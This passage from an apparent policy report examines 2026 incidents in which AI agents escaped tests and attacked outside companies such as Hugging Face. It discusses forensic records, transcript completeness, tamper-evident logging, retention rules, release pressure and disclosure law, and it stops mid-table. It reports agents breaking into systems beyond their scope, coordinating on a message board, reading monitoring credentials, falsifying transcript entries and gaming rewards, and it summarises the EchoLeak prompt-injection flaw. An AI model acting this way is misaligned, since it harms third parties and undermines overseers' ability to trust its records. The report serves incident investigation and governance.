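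An alarm is only useful if somebody has the authority to act on it. AISI ran its own test and could end every run at once. When a contractor hosts the test and a developer supplies the model, each may assume that the other is watching. The examiner should therefore ask who could have stopped the run, including overnight. Under Anthropic's new practices, the monitor should end the exercise when a model exceeds its scope, as well as alerting a person.

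Those practices set no deadline for telling anyone, however. OpenAI has promised to work on clearer notification procedures with its outside testers, and Irregular wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts. It is also unclear who must warn victims. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations itself and had trouble reaching one of them. Google and Irregular each say they made sure the victims knew, while OpenAI says only that someone had notified them. The contracts need to specify who contacts a small company, and how soon, when models from several developers have attacked it.

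## Which records investigators need

An examiner can check a test's instructions, network settings and alarms only if somebody kept a record of them. Developers had kept transcripts of the 2026 incidents, but investigators can't answer many questions from transcripts alone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends what developers should keep. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew up a longer list with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The table combines the main items with the staff records that investigators would need to examine a company's decisions.

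| Record | What it is | What it helps establish | Who holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with raw reasoning | Each agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results | What the agents did and the reasons they wrote down | Whoever ran the agents; often only the developer has the raw reasoning | Routine deletion; runs that stop recording early |
| Action timestamps | The time of each tool call | The order of events across agents and companies | Whoever ran the test software | Nobody recorded them, or the stored transcript omits them |
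| Network and identity logs | Connections made and accounts used | Which systems the agents reached, and with whose permissions | Developer, evaluator, hosting companies, victim | Short retention; shared accounts that hide who acted |
| File-system copies | Snapshots of servers the agents used | What the agents left, shared or changed | The owner of each server | Staff rebuild the server; agents overwrite files |
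| Model checkpoints | Saved copies of the exact model | Whether the model would act the same way again | Developer | Deletion, or replacement by a newer version |
| Prompts and test configuration | Instructions, tools, network settings and scoring rules | What the agents had permission to do | Developer and evaluator | Staff edit the settings without keeping old versions |
| Training data and reward records | Training tasks and the behaviour they rewarded | How the model came to act this way | Developer | Deletion after training; no link to a model version |
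| Alerts and on-call decisions | Warnings, and what staff concluded from them | Who had a warning, and what they did about it | Security teams at the developer or evaluator | Alerts expire; staff decide by phone |
| Staff messages | Emails, chats and approvals | What managers knew, and whether haste affected them | The employer | Automatic deletion; conversations on private accounts |

Investigators usually need several kinds of record at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training; contextual factors, such as the task and the web pages an agent read; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an instruction. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories don't explain why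 the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. The first explanation calls for a better way to mark untrusted text, while the second points to a problem in the model. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine which explanation is right.

Pustozerova and colleagues also want records of who delegated each task and which identity an agent used for each action. Both would have helped at OpenAI. Many of its agents shared one login, so researchers could not tell from the logs which of them had taken an action. The outside researchers had to work out the chains of command by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine whose assignments traced back to a single coordinating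 agent.

Investigators need more than technical logs to learn why staff let a test continue. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) recommend preserving approval and escalation paths, records of accepted risks, and descriptions of the safeguards in place. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An investigator who asks only for automated alerts could therefore miss a complaint or a worried message from an engineer.

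### What disappears first

Digital investigators traditionally collect the most short-lived evidence first. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose an order for AI systems that starts with the temporary state in the chips running the model, the full text given to the model, network traffic in transit and the server's working memory. Stored logs, document collections and agents' saved records last longer. Model weights (the numbers set during training) and training data last longest.

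The longest-lasting evidence is often the hardest for outsiders to get. In the paper's hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The model's developer can link this to poisoned training data with high confidence. The firm has logs but no weights, so it reaches a medium-confidence finding. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the assistant misbehaved but not why.

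The outside researchers reached OpenAI 16 days after the last attack on Hugging Face, when any short-lived evidence that nobody had saved was long gone. Losing the chips' temporary state may matter less than its place at the top of the list suggests, because a model computes most of that state from its weights and the text it receives. An investigator with the exact weights and a complete transcript can largely recompute it, so checkpoints are worth keeping for this purpose as well as for replays.

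The framework fits a break-in less well, because the victim has evidence that the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face at first had no access to the model, its prompts or its reasoning, but the company's own servers had recorded the agents' actions. Investigators can use such logs to check transcripts that agents may have falsified.

### The Hugging Face records

The transcripts that OpenAI supplied included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, though many runs lasted several days. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within its limits on time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance in a website's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

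The researchers tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the researchers' estimates were within a few minutes of them.

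These estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first, especially near the start or end of a run. On 11 July, agents took roughly eleven hours to go from reading files on a Hugging Face server to running their own commands there, so a nine-hour error could put that day's events in the wrong order.

The first set of transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity, because a search for signs of the intrusion finds only what people already know to look for. It was also hard to measure what the search missed. The researchers looked for fifteen messages in this set and found three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. In its larger sample of about 300 messages, OpenAI traced 25% to the set, and thought the true share was slightly higher because its search had missed some matches.

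The final set, chosen by use of the message board, also included agents that did not attack Hugging Face. Investigators need such agents for comparison to learn why the others joined the attack.

The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it, but somebody could still replay the attack later if OpenAI has the encrypted copy and the key. They would also need the test software and settings from July, which OpenAI should keep with the model.

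It is less clear which records survive from the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says in its report that responders preserved the package server's storage on 5 July. But according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI also said that switching to a fresh server on 6 July erased the messages on the earlier board. Both statements could be true if responders copied the storage before the switch. An inquiry into the missed warnings of May and June should ask for that copy first.

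The copy of the later board dates from 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of the machine running the package server. With that control, they could have deleted or changed messages. In the period they studied, the researchers saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to confirm this. A daily copy stored where the agents could not reach it would have removed most of the doubt.

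At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain entries that don't match what happened. The falsified entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and they found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries. They acknowledge that more thorough falsification might leave no sign in a transcript, but they would have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity if agents had become capable of it. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that agents would progress gradually and that the researchers would notice the intermediate cases.

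An important claim about an agent's actions needs support from a record that the agent could not alter. Hugging Face's logs are such a record for much of the attack on its systems. Outsiders have no comparable record of what the agents did inside OpenAI.

### How complete the transcripts were

Wijk and colleagues checked the final set by drawing 100 random messages from the board and having an AI agent search the transcripts for the origin of each. The search found the agent and the exact action for 93 messages, the agent alone for six, and neither for one. (The rows of their detailed table add up to 101, so they seem to have counted one message twice.)

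A sample of 100 messages can put an upper limit on the share written by agents outside the set, but it can't prove that the share is zero. If the share is p, the chance of tracing every message in the sample is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. If the researchers had traced every message in the sample, they could have said with 95% confidence that the share was at most about 3%.

Because one message did fail, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

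(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05

The best estimate is that 1% of the messages came from agents outside the set, with a 95% upper limit of about 4.7%. The researchers describe their coverage as "well over 95%", which fits the best estimate, but the sample alone supports only slightly more than 95%. To bring the limit down to 1%, they would have needed a sample of about 300 messages with none from outside the set.

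Investigators can know which agent wrote a message and still lack the agent's full record. The search did not find the exact action for seven of the 100 messages, so the best estimate of missing activity is 7%, with an upper limit of about 13%. The researchers put their coverage of activity at a bit over 90%. They separately estimated that 3–4% of the agents' activity was lost when machines reset to an earlier state. OpenAI redacted part of the method behind that estimate as a trade secret, so readers can't check it.

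The check covers only agents that posted messages, so it would miss any agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting. Agents that posted more were also more likely to be in the sample. Some agents also shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package server, a figure the researchers found plausible but did not investigate carefully.

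A stronger test would start from the victim's records. Investigators could randomly sample the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted and try to trace each sampled action to a transcript. This would also catch agents that never posted. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Making records hard to alter

Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to store an agent's full context in a form that nobody can secretly change, because some of that context may exist only briefly. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks every later link in this chain, and anyone who checks the chain can detect the change.

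A developer that controls the whole log could still rewrite an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. If it regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, the outsider can later prove that the log has changed, without learning anything about the contents. The original records also need to be on a machine that agents can't reach. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read stored credentials for the company's monitoring tool, so a log on the same network may not be safe.

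OpenAI's staff assembled the transcripts for the outside researchers and assured them that nothing was redacted. The researchers noticed no sign that anything was. If OpenAI had sent fingerprints of the transcripts to an outsider in July, the researchers could have confirmed in August that their copies had not changed. They would also have needed a count of all the runs, because fingerprints can't show whether any transcripts were left out.

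However, tamper-evident storage would not have exposed the falsified entries at OpenAI. It reveals only changes made after a record is written, and as far as the researchers could tell, those entries were already false when the system recorded them. Investigators therefore still have to compare transcripts with network logs, server copies and the victim's evidence.

Outside investigators also need proof of which model acted. Developers can update a model without announcing it, and an investigator who tests the new version may get a different result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a timestamped record that links each observed action to the exact model version, its settings and the information it had. They call this model version attestation, and say that investigators who see only inputs and outputs usually can't verify the version without it. The same record would help a developer with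 many experimental versions identify which one acted.

### How long to keep them

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify whether logs must include tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegated tasks. They also worry that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

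The incidents of 2026 support that worry. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, when a log kept for only six months could already have been deleted. Google's model broke into other companies in May, and Google learned of it in late July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack 69 days after the first notes appeared on its message board. The EU rules would probably not have covered these tests anyway, because the rules apply to high-risk products rather than a developer's internal experiments. The EU has also postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

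Developers had their own retention rules. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. A 30-day limit on test transcripts would have destroyed evidence in all three cases above, while a two-year minimum for tests without safeguards would have covered every known incident of 2026.

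*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep records for a default period and extend it when an investigation may be necessary. It suggests storing records longer from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. However, developers may misjudge which runs are risky before an incident, as Anthropic misjudged which of its tests were online.

Unlike a retention period, a preservation duty begins with an event. In American civil litigation, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, usually by telling staff to follow a "legal hold". Such a duty protects existing records but doesn't require a company to create new ones, so it would not have added the timestamps missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

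Which records survive depends partly on what triggers the duty to preserve them. If the duty had started only when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, it would have come two weeks after the company replaced the package server. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, it would have covered the old server and the staff's discussion of the alert. An early trigger would produce many false alarms, but each would require only a temporary pause in deletion.

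A duty to preserve records should not prevent urgent repairs. After copying the records, responders can disconnect a server, replace stolen credentials and remove malicious files. The duty should also cover contractors, government testers and hosting companies, because each may have the only copy of some records.

### Objections to keeping so much

Longer logs contain more private data that someone could steal or misuse. Sidhu and colleagues warn that replacing names with codes may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes work out whom the data describes. Transcripts of a break-in may also contain data that the agent took from its victim, and every copy given to an investigator spreads that data further. The public seldom needs the personal details. Developers can reduce the risk of exposure by encrypting the original records, recording who opens them and letting investigators read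 them on the premises.

Contracts that promise zero retention are harder to reconcile with investigation. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default, unless the law required it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases. Customers can keep their own logs of what an agent did, but they usually won't have its raw reasoning. These contracts don't justify a developer discarding records of its own tests, during which most of the known incidents of 2026 happened.

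Cost is a weaker objection to keeping text than to keeping other records. A transcript of five million tokens, at about four characters each, takes up roughly 20 megabytes. At that size, all 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry would need 26 gigabytes, and 50,000 would need about a terabyte. Full server copies and network recordings take far more space, so developers may reasonably keep those for less time unless an alert occurs. Poor records can cause a larger expense than storage. OpenAI could not supply the times of most actions when the researchers asked for them, though recording them would have taken only a few bytes per action.

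Developers have a stronger case for secrecy about raw reasoning and training records, which competitors could use to copy their methods. Pustozerova and colleagues add that somebody could attack a company to force it to reveal secrets in an incident report. They partly address this by separating the records a company keeps from those it discloses. A developer can preserve everything, show the sensitive parts to an investigator under supervision, and publish much less.

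They also point to European aviation, where the rules make incident reporting mandatory, require identities to be removed, and protect the people who report. Removing identities will be harder in AI because so few companies could have trained a leading model. But much of what investigators need, including timestamps, alerts and on-call decisions, would do little to help a competitor build one.

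## Does release pressure weaken security practice?

Investigators could also use records of alerts and on-call decisions to test the most common accusation against the developers, that they were in too much of a hurry. Senator Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour, according to Business Standard. The more specific claim about release pressure is that pressure to meet deadlines for training, testing or launching a model leads staff to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

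To show that release pressure weakened security in a particular incident, an investigator would need evidence that staff felt bound to meet a date and that somebody accepted a risk. The investigator would also have to show that this person would have decided differently with more time. That is the hardest part, because people take risks for many other reasons, including not noticing them.

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the model had no launch date. If staff were hurrying, the pressure must have come from a research timetable or from another product that depended on the work.

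### What employees have said

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is probably the best-known witness. According to an Associated Press summary of his view, carried by Business Standard as *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating their competitors than about safety. He was more careful in interviews, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he considers Anthropic much more responsible than OpenAI, where he used to work.

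Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he saw the relevant decisions. He worked on training methods, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had probably left OpenAI by about the time the first notes appeared on its message board in May. He is unlikely to know first-hand why OpenAI's staff let a run continue in June.

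Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Fortune). He was explaining why the companies compete to build AI at all, not how they ran a particular test.

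The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" has the same limitation. Willison counted 1,324 signatories from leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories thought no company could risk slowing down alone, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories know the industry well, and some of them set its pace. But their argument is convenient for their employers, because a company seems less to blame for hurrying if competition forces it to.

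David Robinson's account bears more directly on the claim. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its leading models. After resigning, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that Robinson blames a habit of fixing problems only once they emerge, and cites the Hugging Face attack as an example. Robinson was well placed to see how launch dates affected safety work, and his account makes haste more plausible as a cause of the attack. But it describes a pattern across launches and doesn't connect it to the decisions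 of June and July.

The most specific testimony concerns OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. According to the Sun Journal, three unnamed people told reporters that some of the company's safety staff felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months.

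These reports name a product, a deadline and the work that staff had to rush, but they concern the time available for testing before launch. Shorter testing might miss a dangerous ability, but it wouldn't by itself leave a connection open or a server badly protected. The reports show that OpenAI's launch dates have affected safety work before, which is a good reason to ask whether it happened again.

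Some testimony is too general to show whether release pressure weakens security practice. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that sustained pressure made it hard to uphold core values. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* notes that he cited no specific incident or decision.

People who know more may be unwilling to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on its Hugging Face investigation. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. He says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information, and it does not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three wrote in a joint letter that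 current employees were now "afraid to speak". Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, an investigator who relies on volunteers will probably hear less from OpenAI's staff than before.

### What the companies slowed down, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026, so both were able to slow down in at least some cases. The table gives the main examples from the companies' own accounts and from Axios, which reported the delay to OpenAI's Astra model.

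| When (2026) | Company | What it slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy; paused most new features |
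| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Paused outside cyber evaluations and, briefly, its own; paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| After the July incidents | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; moved staff to safety and security work; held back its largest planned training run; delayed Astra |

The pauses after July are weak evidence of how much pressure there was beforehand. Once a break-in is public, customers and officials expect a company to stop, and carrying on may hurt it more than pausing. But when someone at OpenAI handled the alert on 27 June, nobody outside the company knew of a problem, and stopping the run would have had an immediate downside. OpenAI wrote in August that its later measures had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". So there was an incentive not to stop, but nothing published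 shows that it influenced the on-call staff.

OpenAI also resumed quickly. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold while it validated its safeguards. Two days later it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as Nolan reported from a press briefing. The dates alone don't show whether the company had finished its checks or was unwilling to wait any longer.

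Anthropic's measures in the spring are more informative because it took them before any of the incidents became public. Its security team began a security drive in April that took priority over other projects, including research where necessary. Teams had to meet strict criteria before resuming their earlier work. A company that cared only about its release schedule would not have done this. Yet Anthropic concedes that the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company was apparently willing to spend time on security, but it spent that time on other systems.

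The same post contains the clearest admission by either company that speed weakened a safety check. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and staff could not fix or filter out problems as fast as they appeared. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the misbehaviour in its incidents.

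This supports part of the claim about release pressure. Work moved faster than staff could check it, and the company continued for a while before pausing to catch up. But Anthropic doesn't say what set the pace or whether a launch date kept it from pausing sooner. The checks were also on the quality of training, whereas the open internet connection in July was a fault in a partner's test environment.

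Both companies also had financial reasons to avoid delay. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own. A listing gives managers a reason to keep launches on time and to avoid a scandal. An investigator would need to find out which concern affected the people running the tests.

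### Studies of deadlines and competition

Researchers have studied deadlines in software work for decades, but have paid more attention to ordinary defects than to security. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2020), Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and reviewed 102 relevant papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done but did lower-quality work.

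Experiments don't always find that time pressure lowers quality. Mäntylä and colleagues (2014) gave 54 people two tasks, reviewing software requirements and writing test cases, with and without time pressure. Pressure raised efficiency by about 1.3 standard deviations for writing test cases and 0.65 for reviewing requirements, and the researchers found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods can help with well-structured, straightforward tasks. Deciding whether an odd security alert justifies stopping an expensive run is neither well structured nor straightforward, so the result probably doesn't carry over.

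Other research suggests that weak security often has organisational causes. Assal and Chiasson (2019) surveyed 123 software developers in North America for *"Think Secure from the Beginning"*. Most cared about security, but a lack of organisational support or suitable procedures often hindered them. Tight deadlines can cause these gaps, but so can poor management, even when there is plenty of time.

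*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a theoretical model of how competition might erode safety. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. It ranges from 0, where a team is equally happy whoever wins safely, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

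Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. The runner-up gains from doing so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, its expected payoff from letting the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

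With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead, the chance falls to 40% if enmity is 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3 or less. So a well-meaning team may take large risks just because its lead is small, which is essentially what Coxon and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" fear.

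The model assumes that being safer always means being slower, so it can't be evidence that this was true in 2026. It also assumes that each team knows how much risk it is taking. OpenAI says its managers did not understand what the agents' message board meant when they restarted the tests in July. People can't knowingly trade safety for speed if they haven't recognised the danger, though haste may be why they didn't recognise it.

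Arora, Caulkins and Telang's *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) offers an economic explanation for the habit that Robinson criticises. Once a vendor has written a fix, it can send it to every customer at almost no extra cost, so a vendor with a large market has more reason to launch early and repair defects later. That reasoning is much weaker when a defect causes an agent to break into another company, because no later fix can undo the intrusion.

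### How other inquiries have traced organisational causes

The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a good model for how to show schedule pressure. The shuttle broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board investigated NASA's budgets, schedules and management as well as the wing, examining more than 30,000 documents and holding more than 200 formal interviews.

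The Board found that NASA's leaders wanted to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and that managers had received a screen saver that counted down to that day. The schedule had no margin for unexpected problems. When the Board asked whether the date had put undue pressure on people, senior managers said no, but staff in both the shuttle and station programmes described considerable pressure, and some had begun to worry about safety. If the Board had interviewed only the managers, it might have concluded that there was no problem.

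The Board also linked the date to particular decisions. When foam struck another shuttle during launch in October 2002, managers did not classify this as a serious anomaly, and they let two more shuttles fly, the second of them Columbia, before engineers had finished studying the strike. During Columbia's last flight, managers discussed how the new foam strike might affect the launch schedule. In an email, the manager who chaired the mission's decision meetings called the earlier justification for continuing to fly "lousy".

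Even with this evidence, the Board found only that the countdown to Node 2 may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including those about the October strike. It did not say that the schedule alone had caused the accident. An investigation of an AI developer will usually have less evidence, so it should be at least as cautious. The Board also took many statements in confidence, which would help AI developers' employees who fear dismissal.

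The American Cyber Safety Review Board used a different method in 2024, when it examined how hackers linked to China had read email hosted by Microsoft. The Board could not compel evidence. It collected information from 20 organisations and experts, and Microsoft cooperated. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

The Board's evidence included a comparison with other cloud companies, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. The hackers had used a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, and had no automatic system for doing so. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Board recommended that Microsoft consider giving security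 improvements priority over new features.

This method shows that a company was less careful than it could have been, even without an email in which somebody chose speed over safety. It is less useful for showing why. In the signing key case, the immediate reason was fear of another outage, and no launch date was involved.

The same comparison gives a mixed answer for 2026. Anthropic and Meta are competitors, and both had incidents in test environments built by Irregular, so one unusually hurried developer's carelessness can't explain those incidents, though an industry-wide rush might. The UK AI Security Institute is a more useful comparison because it sells no models and had no launch of its own. It also left its agents online without revisiting the risk in time. Testers may still rush to finish before a developer's launch, but the institute's case shows that a serious lapse can happen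 without a commercial deadline.

### Other explanations for 2026

One alternative explanation is that staff did not recognise an unfamiliar threat. OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could require several kinds of specialist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise the models had got out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Unfamiliarity is a good explanation for the first observation, in May, but a less convincing one for the restart on 7 July, because staff had received several warnings by then.

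Those warnings had reached different people, which suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. OpenAI's planned reforms support this explanation. The company intends to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who may pause or end a run, and who approves a restart, which it would probably not need to do if everyone had already known. But release pressure can make unclear responsibility worse. If nobody has clear authority to stop a run, it continues by default, and a tight schedule makes people less willing to object.

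Staffing may also have mattered. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, and the server crashed over the Fourth of July weekend. The first alert on 19 July, a Sunday, came at about five in the morning in San Francisco. A small weekend team might take longer to react or to find someone with authority, regardless of the launch schedule. OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty.

Test design can explain the open connection in the Irregular cases even if nobody was in a hurry. If Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up, more time might not have helped, since neither knew there was anything to check. But verifying the connection before each test takes time, and people in a hurry often skip such checks. An investigator would need to know whether somebody proposed the check and was turned down, or whether nobody thought of it.

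### Records that could settle the question

No inquiry has yet established that release pressure was a cause of any of the 2026 incidents. Wijk and colleagues had no remit to examine staff decisions, and OpenAI's technical report does not discuss schedules. Anthropic has attributed its incidents mainly to its models' behaviour and the test set-up.

Investigators could test the claim with records that companies ordinarily keep.

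| Record | What would support release pressure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and training calendars | A milestone soon after the decision, with no spare time | No milestone that depended on the test |
| Risk acceptances | A manager approved a known weakness to keep to a date | Nobody had identified the weakness |
| Alert tickets | Staff closed an alert because stopping would cause delay | Staff closed it because they thought the activity was normal |
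| Staffing and on-call rotas | Managers had moved security staff to launch work | Staffing was normal, or low only because of a holiday |
| Messages about stopping a run | Someone wanted to stop and lost the argument over time or cost | Nobody proposed stopping, and nobody mentioned a deadline |

Investigators should collect these records for ordinary weeks as well as the weeks of the incidents. If OpenAI's staff dismissed similar alerts just as often when no deadline was near, release pressure would be a poor explanation for the decision in June. If they dismissed alerts far more often as a deadline approached, the case for release pressure would be much stronger, even if no message mentioned the deadline.

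Officials may already be able to get some of this evidence. Business Standard reported that Hawley had asked for records, due by 1 October, of how OpenAI handled rogue AI activity. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. A request limited to security records might miss the launch calendar and the discussions among product managers, which are the most likely places to find a launch deadline.

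## What the law requires developers to disclose, and when

Officials can ask for records only after they learn of an incident. In the summer of 2026 they often found out because a developer chose to tell them, and Google made no public announcement for about seven weeks. A legal duty to report would remove that choice. Several such duties already existed, but lawmakers had designed them for catastrophes or ordinary data breaches. An AI agent that breaks into another company during a test fits neither category well.

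### Victims, regulators, the public and investors

A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computers may have to explain the incident to the victim, a regulator, its investors and the public. Different laws cover each, and telling one rarely satisfies the duty to tell another.

Victims have the most urgent need for disclosure, because they must replace stolen credentials and find out what the agent took, but they have the weakest claim to be told. Data protection law puts the duty to give notice on the organisation that held the data, which in these cases is the victim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Hugging Face would have had 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to its data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. OpenAI, whose agents had done the damage, would have had no duty under the GDPR to warn Hugging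 Face. The American state laws on advanced AI don't create one either, since they require incident reports only to officials. OpenAI did inform Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the incident, but apparently no reporting law required this. A contract or the fear of a lawsuit can still give a developer good reason to warn a victim.

The state laws require developers to publish general safety documents, but not an account of any particular incident. They also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Officials might try to apply that rule to a sentence in OpenAI's first statement in July, which gave the impression that OpenAI itself had caught the attack on Hugging Face. However, the rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and OpenAI could argue that the sentence had nothing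 to do with catastrophic risk.

The main American disclosure rule for investors requires a listed company to file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, not harm that its software does elsewhere. Google's parent company and Meta were listed in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. If OpenAI had been listed, the incident in which its agents read 956 secrets on its own systems would more likely have required a filing than the attack on Hugging Face. Unlisted companies have no such deadline, though they may not mislead people who buy their shares.

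### The reporting rules compared

Three states have passed laws on "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote that state's RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The third is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

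The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, details the second duty. The last three rows of the table are ordinary breach rules, including CIRCIA, the US critical infrastructure law under which companies report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

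| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
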